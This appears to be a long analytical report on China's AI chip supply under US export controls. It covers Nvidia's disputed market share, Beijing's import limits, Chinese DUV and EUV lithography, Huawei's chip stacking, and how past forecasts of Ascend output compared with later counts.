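Imported chips could replace Chinese ones at a much higher rate in a few years. Chinese chipmakers decide how many factories to build partly by how many chips they expect to sell, so large imports could reduce investment before they reduced sales. And if Chinese supply catches up with demand by 2028, as Bernstein forecasts, each imported chip would be more likely to replace a Chinese one. Nvidia's argument gets stronger as Chinese production grows, but once supply catches up, Beijing could block imports without losing much computing power.

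#### What Beijing's limits reveal

Beijing has already been willing to block chip imports during a shortage. In January 2026, Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. A Reuters source called this "basically a ban for now". In May, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that China "chose not to" approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Chinese firms that had placed orders told Nvidia they couldn't complete them.

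The two governments' rules also conflicted. Washington required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Beijing later eased its restriction slightly. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*.

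Beijing's behaviour supports one part of Huang's argument, that H200s threaten Huawei. Chinese officials would have less reason to leave 600,000 of the chips in Hong Kong if they believed otherwise. Yet the same behaviour makes it hard for Washington to use sales against Huawei. American chips can displace Huawei's only if Beijing lets them in, and Beijing can admit just enough to fill the gaps Chinese suppliers leave.

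The limits may have other causes. Chinese officials reportedly worry that chips passing through the United States for inspection could contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. IFP suggested in 2025 that Beijing might be restricting weaker chips as leverage to obtain Blackwells. Feith thinks some Chinese companies may have had little need for H200s because they were already getting better chips through smuggling, overseas purchases or rentals.

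IFP also predicted that Beijing's restrictions would probably be short-lived or become narrower, because China couldn't meet demand without imports. More than a year later, Beijing still hadn't approved large-scale imports of H200s. So far it has either accepted a bigger loss of computing power than IFP expected or found enough computing power elsewhere.

### Did Nvidia's share of China fall to zero?

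Huang's best-known claim is that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero. He made it in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*, and said again in a 2026 podcast interview that the share was zero. Yet IDC found that Nvidia had 34 percent of the market in the first half of 2026, more than any other supplier. Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* puts its share for all of 2025 at 55 percent.

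| Claim | Nvidia's share | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, May 2025 | 50%, down from 95% | Nvidia's share since the Biden-era controls; measure not given |
| Huang, October 2025 | 0% | Nvidia's current and expected sales to China |
| Dünya, for all of 2025 | 55% | AI processors for data centres |
| Huang, May 2026 | 0% | Nvidia's current and expected sales to China |
| IDC, January to June 2026 | 34% | Number of data centre AI chips shipped in China |

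Huang's figure of zero is best read as referring to new, legal sales. "In all of our forecasts, we assume zero for China," he said in October 2025, according to Quartz's *Nvidia isn't going back to China anytime soon, CEO signals*. In its annual filing for the year to January 2026, Nvidia likewise described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market. The filing deserves more trust than an interview because Nvidia would be legally liable if it misled investors.

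IDC, which counted chips rather than revenue, found 678,000 from Nvidia among about 2 million shipped in China, down 44 percent from a year earlier. According to Baptista and Pan, IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted or whether it included banned chips smuggled into China.

Very few of the 678,000 can have been licensed H200s, because H200 exports were still minimal in mid-July. Smuggling alone is also unlikely to explain the total. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, so if the chips were about as fast as an H100, smugglers would have had to move about as many in six months as in all the years before. Perhaps IDC's count included stock that distributors and server makers had bought earlier, or weaker Nvidia processors that don't need a licence. Either could explain how China received many Nvidia chips while Nvidia recorded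 almost no new sales of its main products there.

IDC's measure is also a poor guide to computing power. TradingPedia reports that the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were as weak as the H20, they would equal only about 113,000 H100s. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal roughly 340,000 at Epoch AI's average for 2026. If the Nvidia chips were all as fast as the H100, Nvidia would be well ahead. Huawei's rotating chairman said in 2026 that Ascend's share in China had passed Nvidia's, according to 虎嗅网. That contradicts IDC's count for the first half of the year, but it could be true of computing power or of a later period.

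Huang's figure of zero was soon out of date, since Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the October quarter. That amount is hard to reconcile with reports from Hong Kong of a stock of 600,000 H200s, which would be worth about $16 billion at $27,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted most of these chips as sales yet, intermediaries may have bought them outside the licensed programme, or the reports may overstate the stock.

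Huawei took only part of the market that Nvidia lost in China. Huang has repeatedly said that American policy forced Nvidia to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei, but Huawei expected only about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. Other Chinese designers took some of the rest. Chinese companies also kept using Nvidia chips that they had smuggled in or rented abroad, and some demand went unmet.

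### What the speakers know and what they want

Nvidia knows what Chinese customers order and can ask them what they think of Huawei's chips. It also has more to gain from looser rules than its current sales in China suggest. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of its revenue in the October quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But China accounted for $17 billion, or 13 percent of revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Huang owns about 3.6 percent of the company, which is worth about $4 trillion, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026).

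In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, sponsored the bill to restrict chip exports, so its summary is hardly neutral. On 3 December 2026, Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. This admission deserves more weight than his earlier denial because it hurts his own case, giving Congress a reason to impose stricter checks on his company.

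Huawei knows its own output but has reasons both to overstate it and to understate it. It wants Chinese customers to see Ascend as a safe choice, and it wants US officials to see no need for tighter controls. When its chief executive said in June 2025 that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements, the remark may have been honest as well as useful in discouraging tighter controls. Kessler gave his low estimate to Congress two days later.

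Huawei's statement that supply is its bottleneck is somewhat better evidence. A company that admits it can't deliver risks losing customers, although scarcity also helps to justify higher prices. Huawei's most useful admission is its comparison of its planned system with Nvidia's, which implied the same 17-fold gap per chip that Huawei's critics quote. Huawei had no obvious reason to understate its chips' performance.

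Chinese state media want to show that domestic chips can replace American ones. Zhang celebrates record revenue at Chinese chipmakers and repeats a TrendForce forecast that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026. IDC counted about 2 million AI chips from all suppliers in the first half, so reaching 5 million would require at least 3 million in the second. But Zhang also reports that HBM, advanced packaging and factory capacity still limit output, and that Chinese chips trail foreign ones in performance and software. These admissions are more informative than the forecast because they run against the article's message.

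Complaints from Chinese AI companies are harder to interpret. Supporters of controls cite them as proof that the policy works. After BIS restricted overseas data centres in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Companies don't usually advertise their weaknesses, but they have a strong reason to object to a rule that hurts them.

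American officials can draw on intelligence about Chinese factories, but their estimates also support the policies they defend. Kessler's bureau is judged partly on whether its controls work. At the July hearing, he was asking Congress to double its budget, according to Rep. Young Kim's office (2026). The White House wanted to justify a sale that would earn the government 25 percent. Officials also have diplomatic motives. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek and CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. An official estimate with no published method therefore deserves limited weight, even when the official may have secret evidence.

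Think tanks that campaign for controls usually have less information than officials but publish more of their methods. IFP wants to bar China from buying the DUV machines it needs for advanced chips, and it tends to choose inputs that make Chinese production look weak. For example, it assumed that 12.5 percent of Huawei's AI dies work and calculated that the United States and its partners had 170 to 180 times China's effective capacity for advanced processor wafers in 2025. With Morgan Stanley's yield figure of 30 percent, the ratio falls to between 70 and 76. Readers can correct the estimate because IFP published its inputs, and the corrected gap is still very large.

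Feith, who asked the Senate to pass several bills tightening the controls, conceded that the lack of H200 deliveries to China might be due as much to Beijing's resistance as to American discipline. If so, supporters of the controls can't count all of the undelivered chips as a success for American policy.

Research firms such as SemiAnalysis, IDC and TrendForce have less stake in any single rule. They sell data to companies and investors, so they could lose customers if they are repeatedly wrong, but striking forecasts also bring them attention. Their full methods are often available only to paying clients. Press reports of IDC's 34 percent figure omitted the breakdown by product, which readers would need to judge whether Huang's figure of zero was misleading.

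## Lithography, chip stacking and forecasts for the 2030s

Forecasts up to about 2028 start from things that already exist, such as factories under construction, CXMT's memory lines and the chips on Huawei's roadmap. Chinese output in 2032 may depend on machines that nobody in China has finished building, so forecasters have to use indirect evidence.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
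|---|---|---|
| Technology lag | How long China took to repeat earlier steps | Whether it can take the next step without the same machines |
| Historical analogy | How long the pioneer needed | How much faster a follower can go |
| Expert judgement | Which engineering problems remain | Precise dates |
| Patents | What engineers are working on | Whether it works reliably or cheaply |
| Tool imports | How much factories could expand | What they make with the tools, or when they install them |
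| Equipment makers' sales | Which techniques Chinese firms are investing in | Which chips the tools are for |

SMIC's lag behind TSMC is probably growing, so a constant lag is a poor assumption for forecasts. SMIC reached 7 nm in 2022, four years after TSMC. Its N+3 process from 2025 is about as dense as TSMC's N6 from 2020, a lag of five years. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to fit about 137 million transistors into a square millimetre, close to common estimates for TSMC's 5 nm process, which was introduced in 2020. The Ascend 970 will probably use N+4 in late 2028. Even if a phone chip uses it a year earlier, the lag would be seven years. TSMC used EUV machines for its 5 nm process, which SMIC can't buy.

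Patents and sales figures are more current but harder to interpret. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) found that a team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. A capable team is clearly working on the problem, but it can file patents without having a machine that can run for a year.

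Besi, a Dutch company that makes tools for bonding dies together, reports its sales to China every quarter. China's share of Besi's total sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy sign that China is investing in chip stacking. The buyers could also be memory makers, or companies stocking up in case the US restricts exports of the tools.

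### How far repeated exposure can go

A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They put water between the lens and the wafer ("immersion"), which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The smallest half-pitch is about 36 nm, so lines repeat every 72 nm at best. Doubling the lines once reduces this spacing to 36 nm, still slightly too coarse for N+3's finest wires, and doubling them again reduces it to 18 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, short enough to print such wires in one exposure.

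DUV machines can therefore print lines as fine as those in a 5 nm process. But the doubling technique only makes parallel lines. To turn them into a circuit, the factory has to cut them and connect them to the layers above and below. This takes more exposures, each of which has to line up with the earlier patterns to within a few nanometres. SMIC gets closer to 5 nm-class density by doing this on more layers and designing more compact circuit cells.

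The extra exposures use up machine time. For example, a machine that can make 120,000 exposures a month can process 3,000 wafers if each needs 40 exposures, but only 2,000 if each needs 60. The extra steps also ruin some dies. If 30 added steps each spoil 1 percent of the remaining dies, only about 74 percent survive those steps.

Industry insiders put the yield from this approach at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If yield halves and each wafer needs 50 percent more exposures, a machine produces a third as many working chips. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* adds that the heavier use wears machines out faster, so factories depend more on regular servicing.

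David Dai of Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Epoch AI expects slightly more progress, with SMIC introducing N+4 and N+5 over the next five years but nothing denser than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* calls EUV the only economical way to mass-produce complex chips from the 5 nm generation onwards. In China, though, buyers who can't get TSMC's chips will pay for ones that would be too expensive elsewhere. The lack of EUV is therefore likely to keep SMIC's output low and its prices high, rather than make denser chips impossible.

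### China's own DUV machines

Even this route depends on foreign equipment. Chinese companies such as AMEC and Naura mass-produce very good etching and thin-film deposition tools, according to *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* (Tom's Hardware), but Chinese lithography is far behind. MERICS notes that SMIC began testing an immersion DUV machine from the Shanghai startup Yuliangsheng in 2025, but warns that volume production can come years after testing.

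Chinese firms now make about five DUV lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) forecasts about 20 for 2027 and notes that the machines still need foreign parts.

Those numbers are small compared with ASML's, but significant relative to SMIC's needs. If each machine supports 2,000 wafers a month, as in the example above, 20 machines could handle 40,000, two-thirds of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced monthly capacity in 2026. That assumes the Chinese machines are as fast, accurate and reliable as ASML's, which early models almost certainly aren't.

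The toolmaker SMEE says that more than 90 percent of the key components in its newest wafer-printing systems are Chinese and that the systems are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the remaining 10 percent could include the hardest parts to replace. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says that China announced an ArF (193 nm) machine some years ago but that he has "yet to hear of it being used in mass production".

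### EUV: a light source, a machine and volume production

Reports of Chinese EUV breakthroughs often don't distinguish between producing EUV light, building a machine that prints working chips with it, and running many such machines cheaply enough for a factory.

China has certainly produced EUV light. In autumn 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a source that it says delivers more than 15 watts and can run continuously for over 100 hours. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. However, ASML's customers began volume production with 250-watt sources in 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

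Power matters because a weaker source has to expose each wafer for longer. If a machine with a 250-watt source can print 120 wafers an hour and exposure takes up nearly all of that time, the same machine with a 15-watt source could print about seven an hour.

Langdao Silex expects commercial production of low-power EUV light sources in three to five years, according to World Journal's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早*. The company presented its device as a component rather than a lithography machine. Its more powerful design has only passed a proof of principle.

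The Shenzhen machine that Reuters revealed in December 2025 is further along. Former ASML engineers helped build it, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. By then it had been generating EUV light since early 2025 but had not made a working chip. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

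Much of the remaining work is in the optics. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses. If the light has to bounce off 11 mirrors that each reflect 70 percent of it, about 2 percent reaches the wafer. If each reflects only 65 percent, less than 1 percent does, so slightly worse mirrors more than halve the machine's speed. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth, and Reuters' sources said the team had struggled to get anything like the optics that Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML.

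#### Comparing the dates with ASML's

ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips followed in 2019. François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, wrote in 2026 that Chinese lithography seemed to be "at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", which gives another starting point for forecasts. The table shows when China would make its first commercial EUV chips under different assumptions.

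| Assumption | First commercial chips |
|---|---|
| As long as ASML took from its first prototype (18 years from 2025) | 2043 |
| As long as ASML took from 2004 (15 years from 2026) | 2041 |
| Half as long as ASML took from its first prototype | 2034 |
| A third as long | 2031 |

China has good reason to expect to develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China isn't "starting from zero" because commercial EUV machines already exist. Its engineers know which approach works, and some of them helped develop it.

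But the team also salvages parts from old ASML machines and uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Second-hand parts may be enough for a prototype but not for dozens of production machines. ASML relies on more than 800 suppliers, and China would have to replace many of them.

The 2028 and 2030 dates are compatible with experts' doubts that China will have a viable machine within ten years, because a prototype could print a working chip in 2030 and still be years from volume production. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines to yield results only after 2030. Commercial EUV chips look more likely in the mid-2030s than in 2030, but nobody has published enough about the machine's optics or reliability to narrow the range much.

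The people giving dates have interests too. Ahn thinks China may publicise prototypes to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo that state-backed projects also need to show results to attract more money. The Shenzhen project was secret, so that prototype is less likely to have been built for publicity. ASML's chief executive, who said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years", has an interest in reassuring investors.

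### LogicFolding

To get around the limit on density, Huawei splits a processor between two or more dies and stacks them, in a design called LogicFolding. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads on one die directly to pads on the other, which allows far more connections than the tiny solder bumps in HBM. A signal that would have crossed the chip on a long wire can instead take a short vertical path, which is faster and uses less power.

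Huawei introduced the technique in September 2026 in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. It says that density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, and that the main processor cores use 41 percent less power at similar performance, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The density figure counts the transistors on both dies but only the area of one. A teardown reported in Downing's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026) found that the lower die is mostly cache (fast built-in memory) and input and output circuits. Huawei has therefore shown that it can bond dies in a commercial product, but it has stacked little of the hot, fast arithmetic circuitry on other arithmetic circuitry.

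Huawei's density figures also shouldn't be compared directly with TSMC's. SemiAnalysis measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre in the previous Kirin generation, while Huawei gives 155 million, probably because they count different things.

#### From a phone chip to an Ascend

Epoch AI uses the simple yield model to show why it is easier to start stacking with phone chips. If 70 percent of 137 mm² phone dies work, the same defect density gives a yield of about 12 percent for an 800 mm² die, which is close to the largest a lithography machine can print. If the factory bonds two dies without knowing which ones work, the stack works only if both do, which happens for about half of the phone stacks but only about 1 percent of the large ones (0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014).

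The 1 percent figure is for the hardest case. A factory can test dies first and bond only the good ones, and Huawei can use smaller dies. The table shows how many working stacks 100 pairs of dies would produce, not counting bonding failures.

| Size of each die | Yield of one die | Working stacks if untested | Working stacks if tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49 | 70 |
| 400 mm² (as in the Ascend 950) | 35% | 12 | 35 |
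| 800 mm² | 12% | about 1 | 12 |

Testing dies before stacking them means the factory has to place them one at a time instead of bonding whole wafers, and Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on tools that bond wafers. For half of the stacks of untested 800 mm² dies to work, SMIC would have to cut its defect density to about a sixth of the level in this example. For 400 mm² dies, cutting it to about a third would be enough. Switching off faulty cores would also help.

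Heat may be harder to deal with than defects. In a stacked chip, heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other, and an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor. Huawei plans three more generations of stacked phone chips before the first stacked Ascend, the 990, in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman is due in 2028, and Epoch AI estimates that the chip's two layers would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as an unstacked Ascend on N+4.

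#### Is 1.4 nm-equivalent density realistic by 2031?

Huawei's roadmap for its Kirin chips shows transistor density rising slowly to 292 million per square millimetre in 2030 and then jumping to 400 million in 2031, which Huawei describes as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Huawei could reach this target without EUV by stacking layers of transistors. Two full layers at the 2025 density would provide 310 million. If SMIC's N+4 process adds 20 percent to the density, two layers would reach 372 million, and SMIC would need only another 8 percent from N+5 or better circuit design. A third layer would also be enough.

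China also has relevant experience. Its packaging firms are among the largest in the world, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory. Huawei's suppliers get a lot of practice from phones, which sell in the tens of millions. The export controls don't cover most bonding tools.

The main objection to the target is that matching a 1.4 nm chip's density doesn't mean matching its performance. Epoch AI expects a stacked chip to trail a true 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost, because its transistors would still be 5 to 7 nm-class devices. TSMC plans to have its own 1.4 nm process by 2029 and can stack those dies too. Stacking more than two layers requires more vertical connections through the silicon, and the export controls cover some of the tools that make them.

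A phone chip with roughly the promised density is plausible by 2031 or soon after. A large Ascend AI chip of the same density, made in high volume, is much less plausible by then because it is much harder to make. The "1.4 nm in 2031" target comes from a phone roadmap, so it is a poor forecast for AI chips.

### How new rules would change the forecasts

Congress may soon restrict China's access to the DUV machines on which all of this depends. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed in early December 2026 to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, the last approval the act needed to be included. Congress has not passed the bill, though it has passed one every year for decades. The act would press allies to stop most sales of DUV machines to China and to stop servicing the machines already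 there. The Dutch government has rejected the act, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

A ban on new machines would take years to have its full effect. Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. A ban would therefore barely change HBM forecasts for 2027 and 2028, but forecasts for 2030 and later would depend much more on Chinese-made machines.

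A servicing ban would work faster. According to IO+, yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. If defects per unit of area rose by half, the yield of the 400 mm² die in the earlier example would fall from 35 to 21 percent, and SMIC would lose 40 percent of its working dies even if all its machines kept running. China could not quickly replace the machines either, since building 340 at 20 a year would take 17 years.

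Restrictions on parts would hurt Chinese toolmakers directly, since their machines still contain foreign components. But the EUV team's use of Nikon and Canon parts shows that foreign parts get through existing restrictions, so better enforcement could matter as much as a new rule. Controls on bonding tools would threaten the 2030 date for a stacked Ascend, unless Huawei's suppliers had already bought enough of them or could use the hybrid bonder that Naura unveiled in March 2026.

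Loosening the export controls could have an even larger effect. If SMIC were allowed to buy EUV machines, most of the forecasts in this section would be obsolete within a few years.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and expects it to reach 52 percent by 2028. Factories in China had little reason to try unproven local tools until they risked losing access to foreign ones. Sales to China also help pay for research at ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, so a ban on those sales could weaken these companies while giving Chinese toolmakers more customers.

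A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China could give Chinese companies access to the technology. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

Chinese toolmakers' market share, like the self-sufficiency ratio for AI chips, can rise just because controls cut foreign companies' sales in China. Beijing's chip ambitions are also older than the controls. MERICS dates the state's main chip investment fund to 2014, five years before Washington restricted Huawei.

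Three people with knowledge of the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had delayed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. This is the best evidence that controls slow China down, because such people might be expected to deny it. The same controls can also push Chinese firms to develop their own tools. The delay is clearest in lithography, where China has the strongest reason to replace foreign machines but still makes only about five a year.

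## How earlier forecasts turned out

2025 is over and 2026 nearly is, so some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. They can only be compared with other estimates, because Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes.

### Huawei's output in 2025

IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated production at 800,000.

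Forecasts made during the year ranged from 200,000 to more than 800,000. In February the Financial Times reported Huawei's production plans, which TrendForce (2025) summarised. In May the Japanese bank Mizuho gave an estimate in a note about Nvidia, which Saleem quotes in *Mizuho*. By early June the Wall Street Journal had reported much higher planned deliveries, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). In September Bloomberg's sources gave separate figures for 910Cs and for dies, in a story that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

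| Date | Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Financial Times, via TrendForce | 400,000 | Planned production of 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, via Saleem | over 700,000 | All Ascend 910 models |
| By June 2025 | Wall Street Journal, via TrendForce | over 800,000 | Planned deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs |
| June 2025 | Kessler, US Commerce Department | at most 200,000 | Ascend "production capacity" |
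| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | All Ascends, with dies from TSMC and SMIC |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | about 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | up to 1 million | Dies for all Ascends, including inventory |
| April 2026 | IDC, via Khaleej Times | 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends produced |

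Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 chips leaves out the 910B, so it isn't directly comparable with the 805,000 from Patel and colleagues. Each 910C uses two dies, so 300,000 of them would use 600,000 of the reported million dies. That leaves up to 400,000 for the single-die 910B, which means Huawei was planning as many as 700,000 finished chips in total.

The two sources still differ on which chips Huawei made. Patel and colleagues' total includes 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, the chips contained nearly 1.5 million dies, about 46 percent more than Bloomberg's maximum. Computing power would differ by roughly as much, because a 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package. The press reports of IDC's count don't separate the models, so the count supports Patel and colleagues' number of chips but doesn't confirm how much computing power Huawei produced.

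In February, the Financial Times reported that Huawei planned to double its output from 200,000 chips in 2024. The planned total was half of what IDC later counted, mainly because the 2024 figure was low. Patel and colleagues estimated 507,000 chips for 2024, and on their figures output grew only 1.6 times, so the growth rate in the newspaper's report was, if anything, too high.

Patel and colleagues also had an easier task than the others because two-thirds of the year had passed when they published. Mizuho's forecast, made with more than half the year left, was within 15 percent of IDC's count. The Wall Street Journal's figure was closer, but it seems to have been Huawei's delivery plan rather than an independent forecast.

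#### What could 200,000 have meant?

The Commerce Department's ceiling was about a quarter of IDC's count. By IDC's figures, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, so it had probably passed the full-year ceiling around the time Kessler gave it to Congress. Some of those chips may have been made in 2024, but too few to make the estimate correct.

Sales figures also suggest a number higher than 200,000. Huawei's AI chip revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, which would be $37,500 per chip if it had sold 200,000. A 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan, or roughly $13,000, at the start of 2026. *Ascend 910*, a technical reference page, prices a complete CloudMatrix 384 at $8.2 million, which is still only about $21,000 per chip with all its networking included. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy about 350,000 chips. So 200,000 is fairly clearly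 too low, but we can't tell from the revenue whether the number was 600,000 or 800,000, because we don't know how many cheaper 910Bs Huawei sold or how many chips it kept for its own cloud.

Kessler may have been counting something narrower. Reuters quotes him on "production capacity" without saying whether that included the dies Huawei had already obtained from TSMC. If he meant only dies from SMIC, pessimistic assumptions about wafers and yield give about 380,000 dies a year, enough for 190,000 910Cs. A count of chips made entirely from Chinese parts would have been close to zero, because CXMT was making hardly any HBM.

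Another possible explanation is that an official heard only the number of 910Cs Huawei was offering to customers. Gulf News reports that Huawei had told customers earlier in 2025 that it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, in addition to about 100,000 reserved mostly for its own cloud business. The first number leaves out the reserved chips and every 910B. This explanation is a guess, and the match may be a coincidence.

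Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same number more loosely a week before Kessler testified. According to TrendForce, he said China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those used in AI training or smartphones. That can't be right for smartphone chips, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year.

The US government knew about the stockpile. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* attributes CSIS's March 2025 figure of 2 million TSMC-made dies to government officials. Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

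### Huawei's output in 2026

The forecasts for 2026 disagreed even more, and the year isn't over.

| Date | Source | Estimate for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | under 1 million | All Ascends, without more foreign HBM |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | 600,000 | Planned 910Cs |
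| September 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | up to 1.6 million | Dies for all Ascends |
| December 2025 | White House officials, via Bloomberg | "a few million" | Capacity to make 910Cs |
| December 2025 | CFR | 1 million; 2 million on high assumptions | All Huawei AI chips |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | All Ascends |

Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies were never meant to become 1.6 million chips. Its sources said Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, which adds up to exactly 1.6 million. The plan was therefore for 700,000 finished chips. (The new chip was probably the 950DT. Epoch AI describes it as having two processor dies, so the other two may handle input and output.)

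Baptista and Pan report the latest available count, IDC's figure of 572,000 Huawei chips for January to June. That is about twice as many as Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support in the whole year, and 82 percent of the 700,000 chips in Bloomberg's report.

There are several ways to extend the count to December:

- If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half as in the first, the total will be 1.14 million.
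- IDC expects the whole Chinese market to grow 19 percent in 2026, to about 4.8 million chips. If Huawei keeps its 28 percent share, it will ship about 1.3 million.
- In 2025, Huawei shipped up to 1.7 times as many chips in the second half as in the first. The same pattern would bring the 2026 total to about 1.5 million, Epoch AI's estimate.

The year's shipments are unlikely to total less than a million, because they would have to fall by a quarter in the second half, just as Huawei ramps up the 950PR and launches the 950DT.

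#### Which conditions failed?

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 if nobody smuggled in more HBM and Huawei didn't use slower memory, which they considered unsuitable for leading models. They warned that smuggling might continue.

If Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 is roughly right, slower memory made the biggest difference, because half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which don't need HBM. Patel and colleagues published days before Huawei announced the 950PR. Bloomberg's story came out after the announcement, but the plan it described covered only two types of chip, neither of which was the 950PR.

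The stockpile also seems to have lasted past the end of 2025, when Patel and colleagues expected it to run out. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Huawei had sent only samples of the 950PR in January and that full-scale shipments would start in the second half of the year. So many of the 572,000 chips shipped by June were probably 910Cs. Huawei either still had foreign memory for them or was delivering chips it had finished in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the stockpile and smuggled memory together could be enough for 430,000 910Cs in 2026.

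The forecast was more accurate about Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues were right that CXMT wouldn't make much in 2026, and may even have been optimistic. They forecast enough for 250,000 910Cs, which comes to 32 million GB. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, which would need only 23 million GB, and that estimate may be too high.

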